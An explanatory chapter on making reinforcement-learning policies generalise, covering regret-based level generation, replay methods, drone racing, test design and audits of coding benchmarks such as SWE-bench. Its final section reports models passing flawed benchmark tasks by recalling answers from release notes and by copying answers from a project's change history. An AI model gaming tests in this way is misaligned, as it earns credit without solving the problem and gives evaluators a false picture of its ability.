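Domain randomisation extends random sampling to the rest of the environment, such as friction or the positions of obstacles. The agent learns to do well on average over the values it encounters.

A policy can have a high average success rate and still fail in rare cases. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of random mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most of them, the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal. If the door blocks the only route in one maze in a hundred, never learning to use keys lowers the agent's success rate by at most one percentage point.

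Independent random draws also rarely produce structured environments. Dennis and colleagues trained agents on grids with randomly placed blocks, which seldom form corridors. These agents failed every trial in two mazes designed by people.

*Procedural generation* can supply structure because a program builds each instance by rules. The rules can ensure that rooms have doors and that the agent can jump every gap. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) defines procedural generation as any process that turns an identifier, such as a random seed, into a level.

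However, anything the generator's rules fix is the same in every level, as the coin's position was in CoinRun. A generator also doesn't adjust levels to the agent's current ability, so the agent may spend much of its training on levels too easy or too hard to teach it anything.

### Regret, and a program that designs levels

Automatic environment design adapts the levels to the agent during training. Searching for levels where the agent scores badly favours impossible ones. When Dennis and colleagues let an opponent that sought low scores apply forces to a simulated hopping robot without restriction, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

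They used *regret* instead. For a policy π and a setting θ of the environment's parameters,

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U is the expected return and π*_θ is the best policy for that setting. The table gives the regret for four kinds of level with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its last column gives an alternative score, *learnability*, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p.

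| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half learned | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable, never yet solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trivial levels have no regret because the agent already does as well as anyone could. Impossible levels have none because nobody could do better.

The best possible return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. It trains three networks together: an *adversary* that builds levels, a *protagonist* that plays them and is the agent the designer wants, and an *antagonist* that plays the same levels.

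1. The adversary places the start, the goal and the obstacles.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It trains the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number and the protagonist to reduce it.

If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary does best by choosing the easiest level that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist finishes it soonest. As the protagonist improves, the levels have to become harder.

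In the two human-designed mazes that agents trained with domain randomisation failed to solve, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against an adversary that only lowered their return succeeded in 10% and 0%.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that if the three networks reach a suitable equilibrium, the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret. It then succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that a single policy can succeed on all of them and that success always earns clearly more than failure. But training may never reach that equilibrium. And if the protagonist and antagonist both fail a hard but solvable level, the estimated regret for that level is zero.

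### Replaying the most useful levels

Jiang and colleagues left the generator alone and changed how often the agent returns to each level. At the start of every episode, their algorithm either draws a new level or replays an old one. After the episode, it gives the level a score S, the average size of the errors in the agent's predictions of its return. It chooses levels to replay with probability

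P_replay = (1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C

P_S is higher for levels with higher scores. In its simplest form, it is inversely proportional to the level's rank, so the second-ranked level gets 1/2 the weight of the first and the third gets 1/3. P_C is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level, which keeps scores from going out of date.

Suppose there are three levels, ranked from highest score to lowest, which the agent last played 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago. With ρ = 0.1, the replay probabilities are about 50%, 28% and 22%.

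Prediction errors are small on levels the agent has mastered and on levels so hard that it correctly predicts it will always fail. They are largest on levels it solves only sometimes, so favouring levels with large errors gives the agent harder levels as it improves, without anyone having to rate their difficulty. This method significantly improved test results in 10 of the 16 Procgen games.

Later versions score levels by estimated regret. *Robust PLR* updates the policy only on replayed levels, and *ACCEL* also makes small random edits to useful levels, such as moving an object.

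### Where the estimates go wrong

Replay methods generally beat PAIRED-style generators, which get one reward for a whole level and so have trouble learning which parts made it useful. According to a research group's blog post, *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, even well-tuned domain randomisation usually outperforms PAIRED. But Mead and colleagues found that replay fails in larger environments, where random generation seldom produces difficult levels to replay. Their generator builds each part of a level only when the agent is about to see it, which makes it easier to identify which parts were useful.

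Estimating regret is hard too. One common estimate compares the agent's predicted return with the best return it has achieved on the level, so it works only if the agent has already had a lucky success. Another averages how much better than expected the agent did, so it can miss regret on hard levels, where agents tend to do worse than expected.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead, citing evidence that both estimates correlate poorly with it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that learnability is zero for difficult settings that are solvable but not yet solved, as in the third row of the table above. Mead and colleagues' new regret estimate has a similar problem, because they exclude impossible levels by setting the score to zero for any level the agent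 has never solved. Without a way to check whether a level is solvable, a method risks either wasting time on impossible levels or missing hard but solvable ones.

One of the blog post's more fundamental objections is that searching for harder levels can produce levels unlike the ones that matter. Suppose an agent has to find its way out of caves where plants grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside. A regret-seeking generator may put lava beside the exit because that is harder, which would teach the agent the opposite of what it needs. The group's alternative, DRED, learns to imitate a starting set of realistic levels and produces new ones by blending them.

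An agent can have zero regret on a finite set of training levels by recognising each one and recalling its solution. Low regret in training is therefore not evidence that the agent has learned a general rule, unless the generator can keep producing levels the agent hasn't memorised.

### Choosing the instruction and the level together

If both the instruction and the level vary, most random pairs may be impossible to solve. For example, the instruction may be "open a red door" when the level has no doors. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that only 2.7% of their random pairs were solvable, and agents trained on these pairs by domain randomisation solved almost nothing.

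The ATLAS method applies Robust PLR and ACCEL to pairs of levels and instructions. Impossible pairs have no regret, so the algorithms filtered them out, and the share of solvable pairs among those stored for replay approached 100%. ACCEL could also edit both the level and the instruction. Starting only from one-room levels with one object and a one-step instruction, it built up pairs that trained an agent about as well as random pairs did.

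A much simpler change helped almost as much. With each instruction restricted to objects present in the level, 83.4% of pairs were solvable, and domain randomisation matched the regret-based methods, with a success rate of about 92% on hand-designed tests. The regret-based methods gained only 1 to 3% from this change. It therefore makes sense to measure how many random instances are solvable, and to fix the generator if few are, before adding a more complicated algorithm.

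### Regret as a protection against wrong goals

Minimising regret may also help when the training reward almost fits a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that ordinary training may then accept a policy that pursues that goal, and they proved in their second theorem that minimising worst-case regret rules out such a policy.

If policies can observe which instance they are in, some policy is optimal in every instance, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every instance, and so also on average over any mixture of them. A policy that pursues the wrong goal may have very low regret on average but a worst-case regret as high as 1.

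The researchers compared domain randomisation with Robust PLR and ACCEL in three grid worlds: the maze with cheese usually in the corner, a similar maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal with as few as 1% of mazes placing it elsewhere, while domain randomisation needed about 10%. ACCEL learned the right goal in all three worlds at every percentage tested, but only when the researchers gave it the highest possible return for each maze, which they calculated with a graph algorithm.

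ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the keys-and-chests world when regret was estimated from the agent's own best result. Chests are scarce in the mazes that expose the wrong goal, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. The estimated regret for those mazes is therefore too low, and ACCEL passes over them.

The protection also requires a generator that can produce mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and a reward that is correct in those mazes. When there were no such mazes to begin with, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some. If the designer's reward doesn't favour the cheese over the corner even when they are apart, heading for the corner has no regret, and no choice of mazes will correct that behaviour.

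### Racing drones on unfamiliar tracks

Green and colleagues faced most of these choices when they trained a drone to fly tracks it had never seen. Policies trained on one track had failed on new ones, and random gate positions would include many tracks that no drone could fly. They therefore built tracks around a path:

1. Pick random points in the flying area, a minimum distance apart.
2. Fit a smooth closed curve, called a B-spline, to them.
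3. Place gates at equal intervals along the curve, facing along it.
4. Discard the track and try again if gates are too close together or too near the boundary.

The curve guarantees at least one smooth path through all the gates, and limits on its curvature make that path roughly flyable.

The drone trained on 96 simulated tracks in parallel. To decide when to replace a track, the researchers couldn't use a fixed reward threshold, because the best possible reward differs between tracks and is expensive to compute. They checked instead whether the reward had stopped changing. One version calculates the rank correlation ρ between reward and time over the last 600 values, and replaces the track with probability

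p = 1 / (1 + 1000ρ²)

If the reward is flat, ρ is 0 and replacement is certain. The probability of replacement falls to 9% at ρ = 0.1 and to 0.4% at ρ = 0.5.

The resulting policy succeeded in 69.8% of attempts on unseen tracks, compared with 2.4% for Environment as Policy, an earlier method that also adapts the track during training. It also completed all four tracks it was tested on with a real drone.

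The choice of tracks mattered more than when they were replaced. Placing the training gates uniformly at random halved the main score, success divided by lap time, from 0.165 to 0.081. In a separate comparison against never replacing tracks, replacing them once their reward had flattened raised the score by about 10%, and replacing them at random times lowered it by 3%.

The halving probably overstates how much the generator would help on other tracks, because the same generator produced 31 of the 40 test tracks. People designed the other nine. Green and colleagues haven't tested very different tracks, moving gates or new obstacles.

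### Whether a wider range costs performance

The drone results also include lap times for specialists, each trained on a single track. These are simulated times in seconds.

| Track | Specialist | Generalist | Environment as Policy | Generalist's extra time over specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 4.75 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 7.51 | 10% |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 4.94 | 37% |
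| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | Crashed | 9% |

Green and colleagues report that their generalist is 14.52% slower than the specialists, but they calculate this as a share of the generalist's own lap times. Relative to the specialists' times, its laps take about 18% longer on average. Green and colleagues conclude that speed and generalisation do not strictly trade off, because their generalist is both faster and far more reliable than the earlier one. This shows that the earlier method was a poor compromise, but the specialists are still faster than the new generalist on every track.

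In principle, training on a wider range of situations need not reduce performance in any of them if the agent can observe everything that differs between them, because one policy can then be optimal in all of them. The drone, however, sees only the next two gates. A policy trained on a single track can in effect learn the whole track and prepare for a turn three gates ahead, which a policy new to the track can't do. The blind agents in unfamiliar houses had a similar disadvantage.

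The generalist also took much longer to train, at 500 million steps, while the specialists stopped improving after about 25 million. After further training on a single track, the generalist became faster than a specialist trained from scratch, in less than a quarter of the iterations. Training broadly first and then specialising may therefore be best for a drone that will race on one known track, although the specialised policy may lose its ability to fly other tracks.

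Training on a wider range of situations can even improve performance on the training task itself, as it did for the robot arm that practised with several goals and for agents in the harder version of CoinRun. For walking robots, a wide range of starting poses generally made performance on the training task worse. A designer can measure how much performance is lost to breadth by training a specialist on a few important instances and comparing it with the generalist on those instances.

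### Extrapolating from one context

Sometimes a designer can't train in many contexts, for example because each would require a different physical robot. If the equations of the system are known, the algorithm can estimate what would have happened in a nearby context. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) does this with derivatives.

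Suppose that in context c₀, action a takes the agent from state s to s′ = f(s, a, c₀) and earns a reward r = R(s, a, s′, c₀). For a context that differs by Δc, their method changes the stored step to

s̄′ = s′ + (∂f/∂c) Δc

r̄ = r + (∂R/∂c + ∂R/∂s′ · ∂f/∂c) Δc

The agent then trains on the altered step as if it had come from the new context, which the policy receives as an input.

A one-dimensional version of one of their test environments shows how accurate this estimate is. The next state is s′ = s + a + c, and the reward is r = s′ × c. If c₀ = 0.5 and s′ = 1, then r = 0.5. For Δc = 0.1, the estimated reward is 0.5 + (1 + 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.65, and the true reward is 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66. For Δc = 0.2, the estimate is 0.80 and the true reward is 0.84. Doubling Δc quadruples the error, from 0.01 to 0.04.

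Chapman and colleagues prove that the same holds for the values an agent learns. If the dynamics and rewards are smooth enough and the discount factor is low enough, the error is at most proportional to the square of the distance from c₀. They call the equation that defines these values the *context-enhanced Bellman equation*, after the standard Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to those of the states that follow it.

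They compared their method with ordinary training in one context and with domain randomisation, which had the advantage of real data from nearby contexts. In most tests on simulated pendulums and walking robots, the new method did about as well as domain randomisation and better than ordinary training. The exceptions included a test in which a running robot had to run much faster than in training, where ordinary training did best.

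The method requires the agent to observe the context, and the version that alters stored steps also requires deterministic transitions. It suits quantities that change smoothly, such as gravity, mass or a target speed. A new wall across a corridor changes the result of a move abruptly, and a derivative taken in the old map doesn't capture that change. Designers therefore still need varied training instances for maps and object layouts.

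## Testing whether a policy generalises

Even after widening the training range, a designer can't tell from the training score whether the policy learned a rule or memorised a longer list of solutions. Only a test that changes something the policy may have relied on can detect memorisation.

### Dividing the instances

The designer first has to list what will vary when the policy is used. For robot arms, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) classifies these factors as visual, semantic, behavioural, or a combination. If the task is "put carrot on plate", dimming the lights changes only the image, while moving the carrot also changes how the arm has to move. Only changes that require different behaviour can reveal that a policy is replaying its training movements.

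The next step is to divide each factor's values between training and testing. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 during training while the other stays at 1. This leaves three kinds of test.

| Test | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Friction 0.7, gravity 1 | Nothing outside the training range |
| New combination | Friction 0.8, gravity 0.8 | Two familiar values that never occurred together |
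| Extrapolation | Friction 1.1, gravity 1.5 | Both values |

Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest and see no reason why standard methods should work on entirely unseen values. New combinations of friction and gravity would be easier if the two had sometimes varied together in training.

A careless split between training and test tasks can let a policy pass by memorising moves. Suppose a designer holds out 100 random start–goal pairs from version (d) of the grid. An agent walking to a goal passes through other cells, many of which are held-out starts for the same goal, so a memorised table may already contain the right moves. The designer can prevent this by holding out whole goals, such as the five on a diagonal, with all 24 starts for each. Every row and column still contains a training goal, so this tests new combinations of row and column. A 7×7 grid would instead test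 extrapolation to new rows and columns.

Two recent papers test policies separately inside and outside the training range. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies gravity and one other property of simulated systems, and reports separate results for when both values are inside the training range, both are outside it, or only one is outside. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) draws 20 contexts each for training, in-range testing and out-of-range testing. It runs ten episodes per context, repeats training with ten random seeds, and reports the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. This keeps a few extreme runs from dominating the result, but it also discards the worst quarter of the scores, so a designer worried about rare failures should report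 those scores separately.

### Why the gap needs the return beside it

A useless policy can have no generalisation gap, and the gap can also mislead in comparisons between competent policies. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun results, the deeper network trained on 4,000 levels solved 95.9% of new levels, and the small network trained on 16,000 levels solved 87.6%. The small network nevertheless had the slightly smaller gap, at 1.6 points compared with 1.8.

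Kirk and colleagues add that the test instances may be easier or harder than the training ones. Easier instances can hide memorisation, and harder ones can make a policy seem to have memorised when it hasn't. A designer can check for a difference in difficulty by training a second policy directly on the test instances to see what return is achievable there.

They still see a use for the gap. Benchmarks seldom resemble the eventual application, so someone might prefer a method with a lower test return but a smaller gap, hoping that its performance will hold up elsewhere. This makes sense only if a small gap on the benchmark predicts a small gap in the application.

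In the traffic benchmark *IntersectionZoo*, policies often got poor returns even in the city where they were trained, so it is hard to tell how much moving them to another city hurt their performance. The policies control the acceleration of some of the vehicles near an intersection to cut emissions without reducing the number of vehicles that get through. When the researchers trained and tested four algorithms within Salt Lake City, and again within Atlanta, all four often did no better than simulated human drivers. The two better algorithms also did worse than the simulated drivers in almost every case on new combinations of familiar road features, and did poorly when moved from Salt Lake City to Atlanta.

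### When one random seed controls everything

Many benchmarks don't let a researcher separate the three kinds of test. In Procgen, one random seed determines everything about a level. Kirk and colleagues list 55 environments for studying generalisation, and 21 of them rely at least partly on this kind of generation. They object that if the seed is the only control, a researcher can choose only how many seeds to train on. If performance drops on new seeds, the policy may have memorised something, but the researcher can't tell whether it was the layout, the enemies or the background. It is also hard to confirm that a test level contains a new combination of features. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate details at random but let the researcher set the important factors, as Obstacle Tower does for visual appearance.

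Results on new seeds can also overstate how well a policy generalises. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box whose position depended on the seed. On 100 new seeds, policies trained on one seed had an average return of −99.1. Policies trained on five seeds averaged −52.3, almost as good as the −49.8 for those trained on 100. When the researchers added noise to the observations, the average for policies trained on five seeds fell to −106.3, close to the −114.8 for those trained on one.

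The same researchers devised a way to check whether a training setup lets agents memorise rewards. They divided the possible states into regions and multiplied the reward in some regions by random numbers between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for each seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the scrambled reward, but those trained on 100 generally couldn't memorise it and learned the original reward instead, unless the scrambling was too severe. If agents can learn a scrambled reward in a given setup, a high training score on the real reward in that setup is poor evidence that they have learned a general rule.

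### One intersection or 164

A researcher who picks a single instance by hand has even less evidence about whether a policy generalises. Jayawardana and colleagues compared six traffic-light controllers, four of which used reinforcement learning. The other two were a fixed-time controller, which repeats a tuned cycle of green phases, and a max-pressure controller, which chooses the phase where traffic has built up most.

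Each method's score is its average delay per vehicle divided by that of an untuned fixed-time controller, so a score below 1 is an improvement. On one intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, a version of PPO called IPPO scored 0.84, or 16% less delay. The researchers then trained and tested every method on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City. IPPO's score rose to 1.7, or 70% more delay than the untuned controller, and it came last. Both simple controllers beat all four reinforcement learning methods.

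Each method trained a new model for each intersection, so IPPO's results do not reflect a failure to transfer from Ingolstadt. Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that a method's results might vary so much between instances because some instances are harder to learn and because designers may tune a task's reward to the instance they use. They also warn that their results are not evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals in general.

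Standard control problems showed a similar pattern. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, four learning methods all scored perfectly on the usual version. PPO performed optimally on 61% of 576 versions with different masses, lengths, forces and gravity, and two of the other methods did much worse. The 61% doesn't estimate how often PPO would succeed in real use, because every version counted equally, including those with almost no gravity.

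For the traffic lights, the researchers weighted each intersection by how common its type is in the city. A method's overall score is

E = Σ pᵢ sᵢ

where sᵢ is its score on instance i and pᵢ is that instance's share of the total weight. Suppose three types of intersection have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a method scores 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 on them. Its overall score is 0.48 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 1.04, slightly worse than the untuned controller, although it does well on the commonest type. A designer could instead give more weight to busy intersections, where delays affect more people, and the ranking of methods might change.

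Training a model for every instance is expensive, so Jayawardana and colleagues compared three ways of estimating E from a limited number of models. Two of them sample instances at random, with or without repeats. The third works as follows:

1. Group similar instances with k-means clustering, using features such as lane count, speed limit and traffic flow.
2. Find the real instance closest to the centre of each group.
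3. Train and test on that instance, and give it the combined weight of its group.

Clustering generally gave the best estimates, and they were reasonably accurate when the budget covered half the family, which still means training about 80 models per method. Testing a single trained policy takes much less computation because it needs no retraining, and the same weights and groups can help choose its test instances. The researchers also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores, since the average can be 1.04 even when delays double at one type of intersection.

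### Restarting the policy somewhere else

When a policy gets a low test score, a designer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, beginning with the start state.

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, did this in BabyAI and MiniGrid, two sets of grid worlds with several rooms and written instructions. They pretrained a policy on demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on 50 fixed combinations of layout and instruction. They tested it on the same combinations, but started the agent at ten random points in each room that the pretrained policy had visited. The task remained solvable from these points but often required a very different route. The table shows success rates in the Four Rooms environment.

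| Policy | Usual starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuned with REINFORCE | 89.6% | 82.7% |
| Fine-tuned with PPO | 89.2% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuned with polychromic PPO | 92.4% | 88.7% |

The difference between PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, did not appear from the usual starts. The new starts can't have been much harder in themselves, because the pretrained policy lost only about five points from them. Fine-tuning with PPO had therefore destroyed an ability the policy already had. The contrast was smaller in other environments. In one where the agent has to go to a named object, PPO fell from 46.2% to 21.1% and REINFORCE from 73.0% to 41.3%.

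Polychromic PPO, the researchers' own method, scores attempts in sets of four. It rewards a set for being both successful and varied, where "varied" means that the attempts visit different rooms. It also runs extra attempts from states along the agent's route, so practice from more starting points may explain part of its advantage.

### Moving the goal or changing its description

When a designer moves only the goal, it is important to record where the policy goes. If it travels efficiently to the old location, it has probably memorised that location or learned a goal that used to coincide with it. If it gets stuck or wanders, the change may have disrupted its behaviour altogether, as an extra gate did to the racing drone.

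A policy will sometimes reach a goal by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in their mazes and found that an agent heading for a visible line stepped on the object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. Similarly, a policy that reaches a moved goal in 20% of such mazes may be doing so by accident.

A designer can also keep the environment fixed and change the goal input. Most recent examples come from robot policies that receive written instructions, but the test works for any goal-conditioned policy. In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), the robot model GR00T N1.7 broke blocks of ice in 77% of trials with the proper instruction and in 84% when the instruction was "The weather is nice today". The policy evidently didn't need the instruction, because the scene alone determined the task.

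Testing a policy in a scene with only one trained goal doesn't show whether it can follow an instruction when it has to. The scene needs to allow more than one goal, so that the policy must use the instruction to choose between them. In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026), a policy given deliberately wrong instructions still succeeded 83.4% of the time in scenes with one trained goal each. On LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene can have several goals, wrong instructions cut success from 98.2% to 7.6%. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) also used a scene with several possible goals, in this case several fruits on a table. When the instruction was changed to name a different fruit, the arm still reached for the original one in all ten episodes.

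Swapping in another valid goal is usually better than blanking the input. A blank may be unlike anything in training, so a failure could come from the strange input rather than the loss of information. Blank inputs do still show how a policy behaves without a goal. *InstructMove* (2026) tested the policy π0.5 with normal, generic and empty instructions, and with instructions naming either another visible object or one that wasn't there. The policy could find the other visible object when the instruction named it, but it often grasped something even when the instruction gave no valid target.

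Policies with random outputs need a further control, because their actions differ from run to run even when the input is the same. *HandsOn* (2026) tested four robot policies on recorded scenes with two balls, where each policy predicted where the hand should be one second later. It compared how much the prediction changed when the instruction named the wrong ball with how much it varied between two runs with the same correct instruction.

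| Policy | Shift after naming the other ball | Difference between two runs with the same instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 14.8 cm | 7.0 cm |
| DM0.5 | 17.0 cm | 8.2 cm |
| LingBot-VLA | 8.5 cm | 8.1 cm |
| HY-Embodied | 7.3 cm | 8.8 cm |

For LingBot-VLA, the shift is barely larger than the random variation shown in the last column, and for HY-Embodied it is smaller, so a shift of 7 or 8 cm is not by itself evidence that a policy responds to the instruction. The test is easy to run because no robot has to move, but it would miss a policy that responds to the instruction only later in the movement.

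### Replaying actions and retraining with new seeds

A designer can test whether a policy needs its observations by recording its actions in one episode and replaying them blindly. The replay has to run on a new instance or with some randomness, such as sticky actions. Otherwise, in a deterministic environment with the same start, replaying a successful episode always succeeds, whether or not the policy used its observations. If the replay still succeeds with these changes, the test is too easy to expose memorisation, but if it fails where the policy succeeds, the policy must be reacting to what it observes.

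Watching a policy play isn't a reliable way to tell whether it generalises. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converted trained Atari policies into small diagrams of states and transitions. The Freeway policy always moved up. The Bowling policy ignored the screen, playing a fixed opening and then repeating a loop of actions, which wasn't obvious from its play. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) reduced every policy it studied on deterministic Atari games to a controller that ignores observations. It suggests that in more complex environments, a policy may store many action sequences and pick the one whose observations look most similar to the current ones. Replaying one sequence wouldn't detect this, but testing on new instances might.

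Retraining with different random seeds tests whether the task determines what the agent learns. If the new policies match the old one in training but behave differently when the goal moves, the training setup did not determine that behaviour. If they all make the same mistake, the setup or the algorithm probably favours it.

A few seeds are unlikely to reveal rare exceptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent in 512 with an unusual preference. If that is the true rate, the chance of seeing such an agent is about 2% with ten training runs and 18% with 100, and reaching 95% takes more than 1,500. They could train 512 agents only because they had simplified the maze, which cut each run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes.

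### From symptom to likely fault

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table lists what to check first.

| Symptom | Likely faults | First checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the same path | The start and goal hardly vary; the policy can't observe the goal or ignores it | Log the start and goal of every episode; swap the goal input |
| Solves one start but not two | The policy memorised one route; the observations don't show which way to go | Train on the second start alone; compare the observations at both starts |
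| Never beats random | Information is missing; the reward is too rare; many instances are unsolvable | Train an agent with full information; start next to the goal; count solvable instances |
| Fails only when the goal moves | The goal was fixed in training; another cue predicted it; the reward fits the old location | Record where the policy goes; vary the goal and the other cues separately |

Users of MATLAB's reinforcement learning software have described some of these symptoms on the forum of its maker, MathWorks. Their reports are anecdotes, and nobody confirmed the cause in the first two.

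beni hadi (2020), in *reinforcement learning and DDPG agent problem*, trained a robot to travel from a random start to a random goal. It learned a single path and kept to it when the goal moved. The accepted answer advised checking that the goal really moved between episodes and that the observations contained enough information. beni hadi replied that the positions did change, but only within a small region. One path might then have been good enough for most training episodes. The post doesn't say whether the robot could observe the goal, which would be the next thing to check.

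In *3D UAV Path Planning using Reinforcement Learning Agent(DDPG)* (Arsalan, 2025), a drone learned to reach its goal from one start in 100 to 150 episodes. With two possible starts, it hadn't learned the task after 10,000 episodes and took the same path from both. The listed observations include the drone's distance from obstacles, its distance from the goal and how fast that distance was changing, but not the goal's direction. The drone could memorise the direction from a single start, but with two it may have had to find the direction by moving and seeing whether the distance fell.

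One reply suggested more varied starts and a reward for facing the goal. Neither change would give the drone the goal's location, because the policy doesn't receive the reward as an input. Adding the goal's direction to the observations would test this explanation directly.

In a third case, *Epsilon greedy algorithm and environment reset do not work*, the user had written code to choose a random start, but episode after episode in the log began at position 14 and continued with the same five actions. A respondent recommended running the reset function by itself to see what it produced. The user found a fixed random seed in a helper function, which had given the task a fixed start instead of the intended random one.

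## Task definitions for language-model agents

In pretraining, large language models learn to predict text from enormous numbers of documents. Developers then often train them by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. RLVR tasks have the same parts as the grid.

| Part | In the grid | For a coding agent |
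|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule that picks each move | The language model |
| Action | A move | The next token (a short piece of text), including text that runs commands |
| Goal description | The goal's coordinates | The written instruction |
| Context | The start and goal cells | The repository (a project's code) and the change it needs |
| Reward | 1 at the goal | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 |

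In the grid, the coordinates and the reward both depend on the same cell, so they always match. In a coding task, one person may write the instruction and another the tests, so the tests can be inconsistent with the instruction.

### A bug report with a hidden requirement

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of an under-specified task from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks taken from real projects. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it, and asks whether they have missed something. An agent could reasonably make the setting work, remove it, or keep the current behaviour and warn users.

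The tests accept only a warning whose wording matches a message the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see. More searching won't help, just as memory doesn't help in the T-maze once the designer has removed the signal.

Training on a task with a hidden requirement can do harm. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several answers per task and compares their rewards. Suppose the agent makes eight sensible attempts, each with a 5% chance of meeting the hidden requirement. About 66% of the time they all fail, and the model learns nothing because their rewards are equal. If one passes, GRPO makes its wording more likely and the other seven sensible fixes less likely. With enough repetition, the model can memorise the required wording, which is useless in any other project.

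### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench's tasks come from problems that the developers of 12 Python projects had already fixed. The agent receives the original report and the code, but never sees the tests used to check its change. The change has to pass both the tests that failed before the developers' fix and tests that check that everything else still works.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, three per task. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. One developer's objection was enough to exclude a task, so the figures probably overstate the problem.

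OpenAI screened the tasks in SWE-bench and chose 500 of those that remained for a new version, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

It had not removed all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

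- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
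- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, were flawed. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models passed flawed tasks because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. When a test requires an unstated name, an agent that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that only understands the problem.

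OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

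Some of the task descriptions were misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass.

The best score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or remembered solutions could explain others. The Decoder also reports that some models copied the right answer from a project's record of past changes. Copying earned the same reward as solving the problem, much as running to the wall in CoinRun earned the same reward as reaching the coin.

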